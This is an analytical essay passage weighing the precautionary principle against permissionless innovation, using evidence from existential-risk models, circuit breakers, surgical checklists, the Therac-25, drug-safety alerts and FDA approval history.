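Before he proposed his narrower principle, Sunstein attacked the strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls it "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

The precautionary principle forbids both approving and refusing a new heart drug, because approval might expose patients to an unknown side effect and refusal might leave them to die of heart disease. Partial approval would combine both risks. Precautionary regulation also has uncertain effects on health, so its supporters would have to prove it harmless before adopting it.

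In practice people do get answers from the principle, because they apply it to some risks and ignore the rest. Usually they count the harm a new technology might cause and leave out the harm existing hazards already cause. This may sometimes be right, for instance when the new harm would be permanent, but then the reason for caution is that permanence, which needs its own defence.

Sunstein's objection does not apply to weaker versions of the precautionary principle. He explains in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the strong version, unlike the weak one, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. A 2003 San Francisco law, quoted in the Econlib article, applies only to threats of that kind, and states that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone protective measures. This forbids very little and doesn't tell officials which measures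 to take. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky complain that it also lets officials ignore harm the measures themselves might do.

Permitting new technologies by default has a similar problem. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk published by the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer conceded that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. His rule needs one as much as the other camp's does, because it permits a technology until someone makes a "compelling case" that it will cause serious harm.

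### Officials, accumulated rules and incumbents

The critics also have an argument about institutions, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the right principle. Any regulator who is held responsible for visible injuries, but not for benefits that never arrived, has a reason to delay, as Henry Miller's supervisor at the FDA had.

The inequality can show how large the distortion might be. Suppose an official feels a share a of the harm from a bad release and a share b of the cost of delay. The official then delays when

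```
a × p × d × L  >  b × c
```

In the earlier example, where L was 50, the delay prevented an expected loss of 5 but cost 10, so release was right. An official who feels all of the harm but only a tenth of the cost compares 5 with 1, and delays. Economists have tried to measure the cost of such decisions, most famously Sam Peltzman in his study of American drug law.

But developers have lopsided incentives too. In the example with L at 1,000, delay prevented a loss of 100 and again cost 10. A company that loses all the sales from a delay but pays for only a twentieth of the injuries would weigh 10 in lost sales against 5 in injury payments, and release the product. Letting the company decide instead of the official would therefore replace one bias with another. Which is worse depends on the industry, on how much of the harm companies pay for, and on whether patients or customers can organise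 to pressure the regulator.

Rules also tend to accumulate. An agency has a reason to add one after an accident, but an official who repeals one gets little credit for the savings and much of the blame if the accident happens again. Each rule may look worthwhile on its own, but together they can make the product too expensive to build, as critics say happened to nuclear power. A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* proposes a trigger that makes officials revisit each decision after conditions may have changed. This is effectively an exit condition, and a supporter of caution could accept it without giving up much.

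Finally, established companies can use rules against new ones. Thierer says that incumbents exploit fear of new technologies to defend the older ones they sell, and his examples include the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft. Rules can favour large firms even when nobody lobbies for them. If a rule costs $10 million to comply with, that is 1 percent of sales for a firm that sells $1 billion, but half for a firm that sells $20 million. Wildavsky feared that driving out smaller firms would make accidents worse as well as raise prices. If only a few large organisations can afford to operate, they are likely to respond to a surprise in the same way, and they may all be wrong.

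This is a good reason to examine who asked for a rule and who pays for it. But the rule may still be useful, since a test that keeps out small firms may also keep out dangerous products. An agency influenced by incumbents may be too strict with newcomers and too lenient with the incumbents' products. More independent checking would remedy that, but the critics seldom ask for it.

### Time spent in danger

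The critics' case so far has mostly concerned ordinary harms. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) extend it to the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They ask how faster progress in technology as a whole would affect that risk. They start from the premise that dangerous technologies already exist, so halting progress would not make us safe.

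In their basic model, the danger in any year depends on the current state of technology. The total danger from one stage of development is the danger per year multiplied by the years spent there. Suppose a stage carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. A civilisation that takes 100 years to cross it has about a 9.5 percent chance of being destroyed on the way, compared with about 4.9 percent if it takes 50 years. If it stops there for good, catastrophe is eventually certain. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky".

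Speed helps only if later stages are safer. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls toward zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because richer people will pay more for safety. As consumption grows, an extra dollar of it matters less and staying alive matters more. The risk may therefore rise at first and decline later, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution. In their model, long-run survival is possible only if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half.

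Aschenbrenner's first version, from 2020, tied danger to consumption. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology itself probably drives the worst risks. The 2024 model ties danger directly to technology and still produces the curve, provided a society can make itself safer by giving up some consumption.

Speed has a small effect in their simulation. They set today's danger at 0.1 percent a year, and it peaks around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, while a complete halt for one year would lower it by less than 0.1 points. A pause would therefore improve the chance of survival if people used the year to reduce later danger by more than that.

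The result can reverse if the danger comes from the act of advancing. Each new technology may be like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a comparison that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from the economist Charles Jones. Pulling faster doesn't change the number of pulls, so the total danger stays the same, and only stopping reduces it. What matters is how the yearly danger responds to speed. Leaving aside any change in safety policy, the effect of doubling the pace is:

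| Danger per year | Time spent advancing | Total danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Halves | Halves |
| Doubles | Halves | Stays the same |
| Quadruples | Halves | Doubles |

The last row could describe a field where hurried teams skip checks, or where several new hazards arrive before anyone has learned to handle the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy can make faster progress safer even in some of these cases. But this result applies only once society has begun giving up consumption for safety, which starts around 2049 in their simulation. It also relies on measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

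Both kinds of danger probably exist, which implies a best speed somewhere between a halt and a sprint. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the speed with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A simple formula shows what this depends on. Let g be the pace, with today's pace equal to 1, s the yearly danger from technologies that already exist, and k × g² the yearly danger from advancing. Crossing a stage takes time in proportion to 1/g, so

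```
Total danger is proportional to  (s + k × g²) / g  =  s/g + k × g
It is lowest when                g = √(s/k)
```

If s and k are both 0.1 percent, today's pace is the safest, but if k is 0.4 percent, half of today's pace is safer. Nobody has measured either number, so the safest pace may be above zero and still slower than today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, nevertheless interprets it as showing that slowing down is usually a mistake.

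The model also speeds up everything together, which policy rarely does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research. In one of their examples, danger grows with technology while protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, so speeding up the technology alone makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. Amodei's argument for pacing similarly assumes that safety research can't simply be sped up along with everything else.

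In their main model, progress reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, so they are not arguing against regulation. They suggest that Andreessen may oppose ever giving up much consumption for safety, and say that nothing in their paper supports this. They also assume that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly. They say policy would have to fail badly and for a long time for a general slowdown to reduce total risk from existing technologies. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing such catastrophes even by conventional standards.

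## The case for friction at chosen points, and whether such checks work

The two camps described so far argue mostly about the pace of a whole technology. A third group would let most work go as fast as people can do it and add friction only where a mistake becomes irreversible. Jeff Bezos applied a well-known version of this idea to management in his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders. He compared most decisions to two-way doors, because they can be reversed, and said small groups should make them quickly. He thought the few decisions that are one-way doors deserve slow deliberation, and complained that large companies tend to use the slow process for everything.

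Much of the appeal of checking only chosen steps is the time it saves. Suppose a laboratory takes 1,000 steps a week, ten of which it can't undo, and a second person needs six minutes to check each step. Checking everything takes 100 hours a week, while checking only those ten takes one. If nearly all the serious losses would come from those ten steps, the laboratory gets nearly all the protection in a hundredth of the time.

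Somebody has to identify those ten steps beforehand, which is difficult. Some are obvious, such as launching a missile or publishing an AI model that anyone can copy. Others look routine at the time. A city can tear up any one road, but after 50 years of building around the car it can't easily go back, even though no single decision along the way looked irreversible.

A check on one step also finds only errors the checker can recognise. A second reviewer of the Castle Bravo bomb would probably have made the same mistake about lithium. Friction at chosen points therefore works mainly against slips, haste and misuse.

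### Four ways in which friction helps

The simplest benefit of friction is time to notice a mistake. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that friction lets people stop, deliberate and second-guess themselves. Stock exchanges apply the idea with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. American exchanges introduced them after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in a day. Under the current rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The 7 percent threshold triggered four halts in March 2020, and the index did not reach the 13 percent threshold on any of those days. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

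China's first stock market circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016 and lasted four days. A 5 percent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The thresholds were so close together that traders who had sat through the first halt had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, in case a second halt prevented them from selling. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues later modelled this "magnet effect", in which a threshold makes prices more likely to reach it. Longer pauses in technology development may have the same problem, since a developer who expects a moratorium has a reason to hurry before it starts.

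A second person can catch the first person's mistakes or stop a deliberate wrong act. Launching an American nuclear missile takes two officers, each of whom must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act. Their key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. If two inspectors each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, only one error in a hundred gets past both.

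The gain from a second inspector disappears if both make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together or read the same faulty instrument. Adding one can even let more errors through, because people who know they have a backup may take less care, as the political scientist Scott Sagan points out in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). If each inspector relies on the other and starts missing 40 errors in a hundred, 16 get past both, which is worse than one careful inspector working alone. The second inspector must also be free to say no. Whether this is so in aviation is contested, because manufacturers' own employees do part of the certification.

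Friction can also make misuse much harder with little inconvenience to honest users. *Desirable Inefficiency*, by Ohm and Frankle, collects examples from computing, where engineers normally try to make everything faster. An iPhone locks for a while after a mistyped passcode, and for longer after each further mistake. Without such delays, a thief's computer trying ten four-digit codes a second would get through all 10,000 in about 17 minutes. At one attempt an hour, it would need more than a year, while an owner who mistypes once would hardly notice the delay.

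An old proposal against junk email works the same way, by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. If the puzzle takes ten seconds, a person who writes 20 messages a day loses almost nothing, but a spammer who wants to send a million needs about 116 days of computing. The blogger Zvi writes in *Levels of Friction* that even barriers people could easily overcome make them do something far less often.

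Determined attackers are harder to deter. WhatsApp restricts the forwarding of messages to slow the spread of false news. *Fact and Friction*, by Ohm and two colleagues, confirmed many of the company's claims about how these restrictions work, but also found many ways around them. This kind of friction is therefore better suited to deterring many casual offenders than one expert.

Ohm and Frankle also like friction because regulators can adjust it like a dial, whereas a ban is either on or off. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. No human investor would notice, but the delay is long enough to reduce the advantage of high-speed traders, who call the delay unfair. For more harmful uses of technology, Ohm and Frankle imagine a much slower "server on Mars". A facial recognition service might answer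 only after an hour, too late to help a predator who wants to win a child's trust at a playground. If an hour proved too long or too short, the regulator could change it. A slightly wrong rule would then do less damage, provided that somebody does adjust it.

Finally, friction can make people think, which waiting alone doesn't guarantee. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes impulsive acts, which a waiting period can curb, from automatic ones, which need an interruption. Frischmann and Benesch cite a 2008 experiment in which Serge Egelman and colleagues sent volunteers emails that led to fraudulent websites. When the browser blocked the page until the user made a choice, 79 percent of people heeded the warning. When it showed a warning without blocking the page, only one person did.

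Even friction that works has drawbacks. Speed bumps reduce injuries to pedestrians but can delay ambulances, so cities put them on selected streets. In an interview for Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann says the hard part is working out when, where and in what form to add friction.

### A pause before surgery

The largest test of a short pause before an irreversible step comes from surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO) at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped to go through the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. They confirmed who the patient was and where the surgeon would cut, checked that someone had given antibiotics,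 introduced themselves by name, and counted the sponges and needles.

The results led hospitals around the world to adopt checklists quickly. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when almost every hospital in Ontario, a province of 13 million people, adopted checklists after the government announced that it would publish how often each hospital used them. Both teams compared patients treated before the change with those treated after it.

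| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals** | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| **Operations** | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| **Deaths** | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| **Complications** | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Chance could explain the small changes in Ontario but is very unlikely to explain the larger ones in the first study. Neither team assigned the checklist at random, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected either result.

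One likely reason for the gap is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations, but they were reporting on themselves. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the compulsory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since staff may skip a checklist when a patient is already close to death.

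Hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. At each of the eight hospitals in the first study, a local researcher led the work, learned where the hospital's practice was weak, and taught the staff. Ontario required no team training.

Ontario also had less room for improvement, since 61 percent of the operations there were day cases and a fifth were on eyes. In the first study, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9 to 0.6 percent at those in rich countries, though the second drop could again be chance.

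People may also work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because the teams knew about the study either way. Journals are also more likely to publish a hospital's success with a checklist than its failure.

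Judging by results at individual hospitals, the checklist probably helps most where staff have been leaving out a step already known to be useful. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including timely antibiotics. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. The link is plausible because antibiotics prevent infections, which fell sharply there. At one hospital in a rich country, staff completed all six steps for 94 percent of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork might explain this, but so might the Hawthorne effect or chance.

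The checklist may have saved lives in Ontario, but the study there makes it very unlikely that the policy came close to halving deaths. The study's margin of error runs from a 20 percent cut in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. If the measured fall was real, the checklist saved one life in about every 1,700 operations, which is well worth a few minutes' talk.

Later results are better where hospitals put more work into using the checklist, though the evidence is weak. Fourteen South Carolina hospitals volunteered for a checklist programme with twelve steps. *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths* (Becker's ASC Review) reports that their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose. *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* (Harvard Gazette) puts the reduction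 at 22 percent. But hospitals that volunteer for and complete such a programme may be better run anyway.

In Scotland, the checklist was associated with a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, but it was one part of a national safety programme. Researchers at two Norwegian hospitals randomised the order in which departments began using the checklist, and complications fell. However, they left out the quarter of operations in which staff hadn't complied. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises this flaw. A 2024 assessment, *Safety of surgery*, found that the combined analyses consistently show fewer deaths and complications, but it rated confidence in those analyses as "critically low".

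### A machine that lost its locks

Clearer evidence comes from a case in which a manufacturer removed friction. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, the machine used a beam about a hundred times stronger than for electron treatment and placed a metal target in its path. If the strong beam ran without the target, it hit the patient directly. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients in the United States and Canada received massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

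An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks that guarded against this whatever the software did. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. It also removed a smaller piece of friction. Operators originally had to type the settings they had made by hand in the treatment room into the console, so the computer could compare the two. When they complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the values by pressing the return key.

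In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed X for X-rays when she meant E for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software could miss corrections made within about eight seconds. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". She pressed P to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the patient received a second burst. His doctor had prescribed a radiation dose of 180 rads, but later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 rads or more.

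The same software error existed in the Therac-20. A physicist in Chicago found that his machine blew fuses when students typed in settings in unusual ways. The physical locks were shutting off the beam, and nobody was hurt. Such a clean comparison is rare, because the two machines shared a flaw and only one had the locks. AECL had already designed them, so the expense of keeping them would have been small compared with the harm of a death.

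The Therac-25 had plenty of another kind of friction. It stopped so often that a therapist at one clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Nearly all were harmless, and operators could continue with one keystroke. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

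### Warnings that people learn to dismiss

Hospital software has the same problem on a much larger scale. When a doctor orders a drug, the computer may warn that the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that interacts with it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these warnings.

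Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined more than 157,000 alerts at outpatient clinics and found that doctors overrode about half of them. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. So the software was producing many needless warnings, and doctors were also dismissing many that mattered.

The two problems are connected. Suppose two alerts in a hundred concern a real danger, and each takes 30 seconds to consider. A doctor who considers all hundred spends 50 minutes to find two dangers. Most doctors will start clicking through the alerts without considering them, including the two that matter. Adding an alert therefore lowers d, the chance of catching an error, for every alert already there, though the person who adds it may see no downside.

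One remedy is to have fewer alerts and make the serious ones harder to dismiss. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose systems used the same information about drug interactions. One displayed all warnings the same way, and doctors accepted 34 percent of the most severe. The other ranked warnings by severity and blocked any order that triggered one of the most severe, so doctors there always complied with those.

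Blocking an order has its own risks. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a warning that nearly blocked doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. Doctors gave up the second drug in 57 percent of cases, against 14 percent in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the warning had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. A firm check therefore needs a quick route around it for exceptions, but not one so easy that people use it all the time.

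Readers of AI-written text also have to decide which parts deserve their attention, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. According to Fortune (2024), researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested whether highlighting would help, in an experiment with 140 of the firm's research staff. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that participants wrote two company summaries using text from ChatGPT, and that the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of that text.

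| Version of the text | Omissions noticed | Extra time on the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 17% | |
| Likely errors and omissions marked | 54% | No significant difference |
| Probably correct passages marked too | 48% | 43% and 61% |

People who saw no highlighting also missed more errors, 31 percent more in the first task and 10 percent more in the second. Marking the correct passages as well took much more time and brought no clear benefit, which fits the experience with drug alerts.

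The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of friction, because the highlighting also told people where to look. The researchers did the highlighting partly by hand, and a real tool would presumably miss some errors and mark some sound passages as wrong. The final summaries were still 60 to 80 percent identical to the AI's text. Participants who had seen the highlighting were no more likely to say they now knew what errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, says that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

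### When safeguards cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a deeper objection, that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, he classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident that begins with several small failures, however good its staff. Each new safeguard adds parts that can fail and signals that operators must interpret in a crisis.

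His examples include the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966. A piece of zirconium that designers had added late in the project as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan described similar cases in the American nuclear forces. In 1968 the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. One of these bombers, carrying nuclear weapons, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station, commanders might have taken the sudden silence for a Soviet attack, which was the mistake the bomber was there to prevent.

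Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, including air traffic control centres, a nuclear power plant and aircraft carriers. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described the carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Young crews with high turnover launch and land aircraft in quick succession on a small deck. Several people watch each landing for the same faults, and even a junior sailor can stop it. The crew trains constantly, and in an emergency senior officers defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Commanders reward people for reporting their own errors. When a sailor on one carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, aircraft in the air had to land elsewhere until the crew found it, and his commander praised him in front of the ship's company.

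This is good evidence that overlapping checks can work, and that how people treat each other matters as much as the equipment. It doesn't refute Perrow, because the Berkeley group picked organisations with good records and so can't say how many others had the same habits and failed. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, since he can always say that a safe system just hasn't had its accident yet.

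Practice may explain some of the disagreement. An aircraft carrier's crew handles thousands of landings a year and learns at once when one goes badly. People who guard against a disaster that may come once in a century get no such practice, and many irreversible harms are that rare. This favours safeguards that depend as little as possible on alertness and interpretation, such as the Therac-20's interlocks, which shut off the beam without anyone having to understand why.

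### Where the three positions part

All three camps accept some checks. They differ mainly in what they believe about five questions of fact.

- Which error costs more, releasing something harmful or withholding something good? Supporters of caution expect the first and its critics the second. Medicines provide the best evidence, because countries have approved the same drugs at different times.
- Do safety rules pay for themselves, or do they strangle an industry? Aviation and nuclear power both developed under strict rules, with very different commercial results.
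- Do pauses end? A stop of one year that becomes a stop of twenty has a far larger c than its supporters counted. Biologists have agreed to several pauses, some with a clearer exit condition than others.
- Does an accident or a ban do the longer damage? If fields recover quickly from accidents, the commercial argument for caution loses much of its force. Gene therapy and engineered crops allow a rough comparison.
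- Does restraint survive rivals? Friction at a few chosen points suffers least from competition, because it takes so little time, but a rival can still skip the check.

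## Medicines: which error costs more lives, approving too early or too late?

A new medicine must pass a series of checks before a company may sell it in the United States. Only about one in six drugs that enter human trials passes them all.

- The company tests the drug in animals, then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, which the agency can block.
- In Phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers.
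- In Phase 2, they give the drug to a larger group of patients, often a few hundred, and look for a first sign that it works.
- In Phase 3, they assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment.
- FDA staff review the evidence, normally within ten months, or within six if the drug would be a major advance.
- After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects and can require new warnings or take the drug off the market.

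By custom, a Phase 3 trial has to meet a standard that a useless drug would pass by luck at most 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials, and a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. Getting from the first human test to approval takes about eight years on average.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Modern drug approval requirements owe much to thalidomide, which the FDA kept off the American market. The German company Chemie Grünenthal marketed it as a sedative without side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Grünenthal's American partner, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. West Germans were then taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, and Merrell regarded approval as a formality.

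The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. If she did not object within 60 days, the drug would go on sale automatically. She objected because Merrell had sent doctors' testimonials instead of the proper trials she expected, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Reports then appeared in Britain that the drug caused painful nerve damage. Merrell called, wrote and visited, but Kelsey kept asking for better evidence until late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or stunted limbs.

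Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 in Germany and 17 in the United States. The United States had over three times as many people as West Germany, so similar use there might have harmed about 8,000 American babies.

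Few delays have been more clearly beneficial than Kelsey's. But she learned of the birth defects because women in other countries were taking the drug while she waited, not from studying the application. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned of them unless someone had tested thalidomide on pregnant animals, which companies did not routinely do.

Congress responded with the 1962 amendments to the drug law. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA control over human trials and companies' advertising claims, and ended automatic approval.

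In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that this law was a worse disaster than thalidomide itself. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness addressed a different problem, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative and the old law had kept it off the market. But they go too far in saying that the new law would have done little or nothing to prevent the first tragedy. Merrell had already given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for "experimental" use with almost no supervision, and some of the 17 cases came from those tablets. The new law's control over trials prevented that kind of distribution. Ending automatic approval also mattered, because a reviewer with a larger backlog than Kelsey's might have missed the deadline.

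### What waiting cost

Companies introduced about 41 new chemical compounds a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the 1962 amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the market and the number of drugs already developed. Applied to later years, the same equation predicted 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the entire gap of 25 to the law and found little sign that the missing drugs would have been useless. He estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

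The equation is a weak guide to what would have happened without the law. It rests on 15 years of data and includes only influences on demand, so any other change around 1962 shows up as an effect of regulation. FDA officials argued that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies so badly that innovation would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

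*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific problems and the same alarm over thalidomide but did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that American regulation had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, accounting for more than a third of the total cost increase. The FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

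Their estimate may be too low, because British companies also sold drugs in America and had to meet its rules. But the estimate relies on only two years of British data from before the change. Peltzman seems to have been right that the law greatly reduced innovation, but wrong to blame it for all of the decline.

Fewer drugs do not necessarily mean more deaths, and Peltzman's paper left out any gain in safety. But Lichtenberg's *How many life-years have new drugs saved?* compared 66 diseases in 27 countries and estimated that people would have lost 2.16 times as many years of life before age 85 in 2013 if no new drugs had appeared after 1981. Rules that kept out even a small share of those drugs would have led to many deaths, unless the missing drugs were mostly poor ones.

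Critics also pointed to the "drug lag", the years Americans waited for drugs that Europeans could already buy. According to a 1979 article from the Cato Institute, the lag was obvious by the late 1960s and had worsened since. Beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs, were the standard example. British doctors had several that Americans did not, and one, practolol, reduced deaths after heart attacks in a trial published in 1975. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer soon withdrew it from general use. Americans missed both the benefit and the injuries, so a fair estimate of the lag's effect has to count both.

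Congress reduced the lag in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. The FDA used the fees to hire more reviewers, and by the 2000s it usually approved new drugs before its European counterpart did. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They calculated this by estimating the economic gain from drug sales, at $14 billion to $31 billion, and dividing it by $100,000 per year of life, not by counting patients who survived.

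Philipson and colleagues also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary of their work, gives an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 years of life lost. On these figures, faster approval was clearly worthwhile, although one drug puts that conclusion in doubt.

### What haste cost

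The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month review. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it caused heart attacks. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They assumed that 44 percent of those patients died, which would mean Vioxx killed 39,000 to 62,000 people. Another FDA official, Sandra Kweder, objected that these figures came from a model and were not real deaths.

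Philipson and colleagues counted only 1,349 Vioxx deaths because they relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. Few doctors report a heart attack as a side effect when the patient is 65 and might have had one anyway. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death took away 16 years of life. On that assumption, Graham's lower figure amounts to more than 600,000 years of life lost, about twice their highest estimate of the years gained through faster review.

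This comparison is fair only if a slower review would have stopped Vioxx, which seems doubtful. About 20 million Americans took it, so even 140,000 cases is fewer than one user in a hundred, and the trials before approval were too small and short to show such a risk reliably. The clearest warning came in 2000, when a trial of about 8,000 patients found at least four times as many heart attacks among those on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA did not add a heart warning to the label until 2002, and sales continued until a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk.

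So a few more months reviewing the original data would probably have achieved little. A large heart trial before approval might have found the danger, and a quicker response to the 2000 trial would have prevented much of the harm. The case also weakens the critics' claim that a bad drug produces a signal that leads to its removal, because removing this one, among the best-selling drugs in the country, took more than five years.

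Review deadlines offer a more direct test of whether rushed approvals cause harm. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline caused more safety problems later. They counted withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind. *News Briefs*, a medical newsletter's report on the study, lists Vioxx among the drugs approved just before a deadline.

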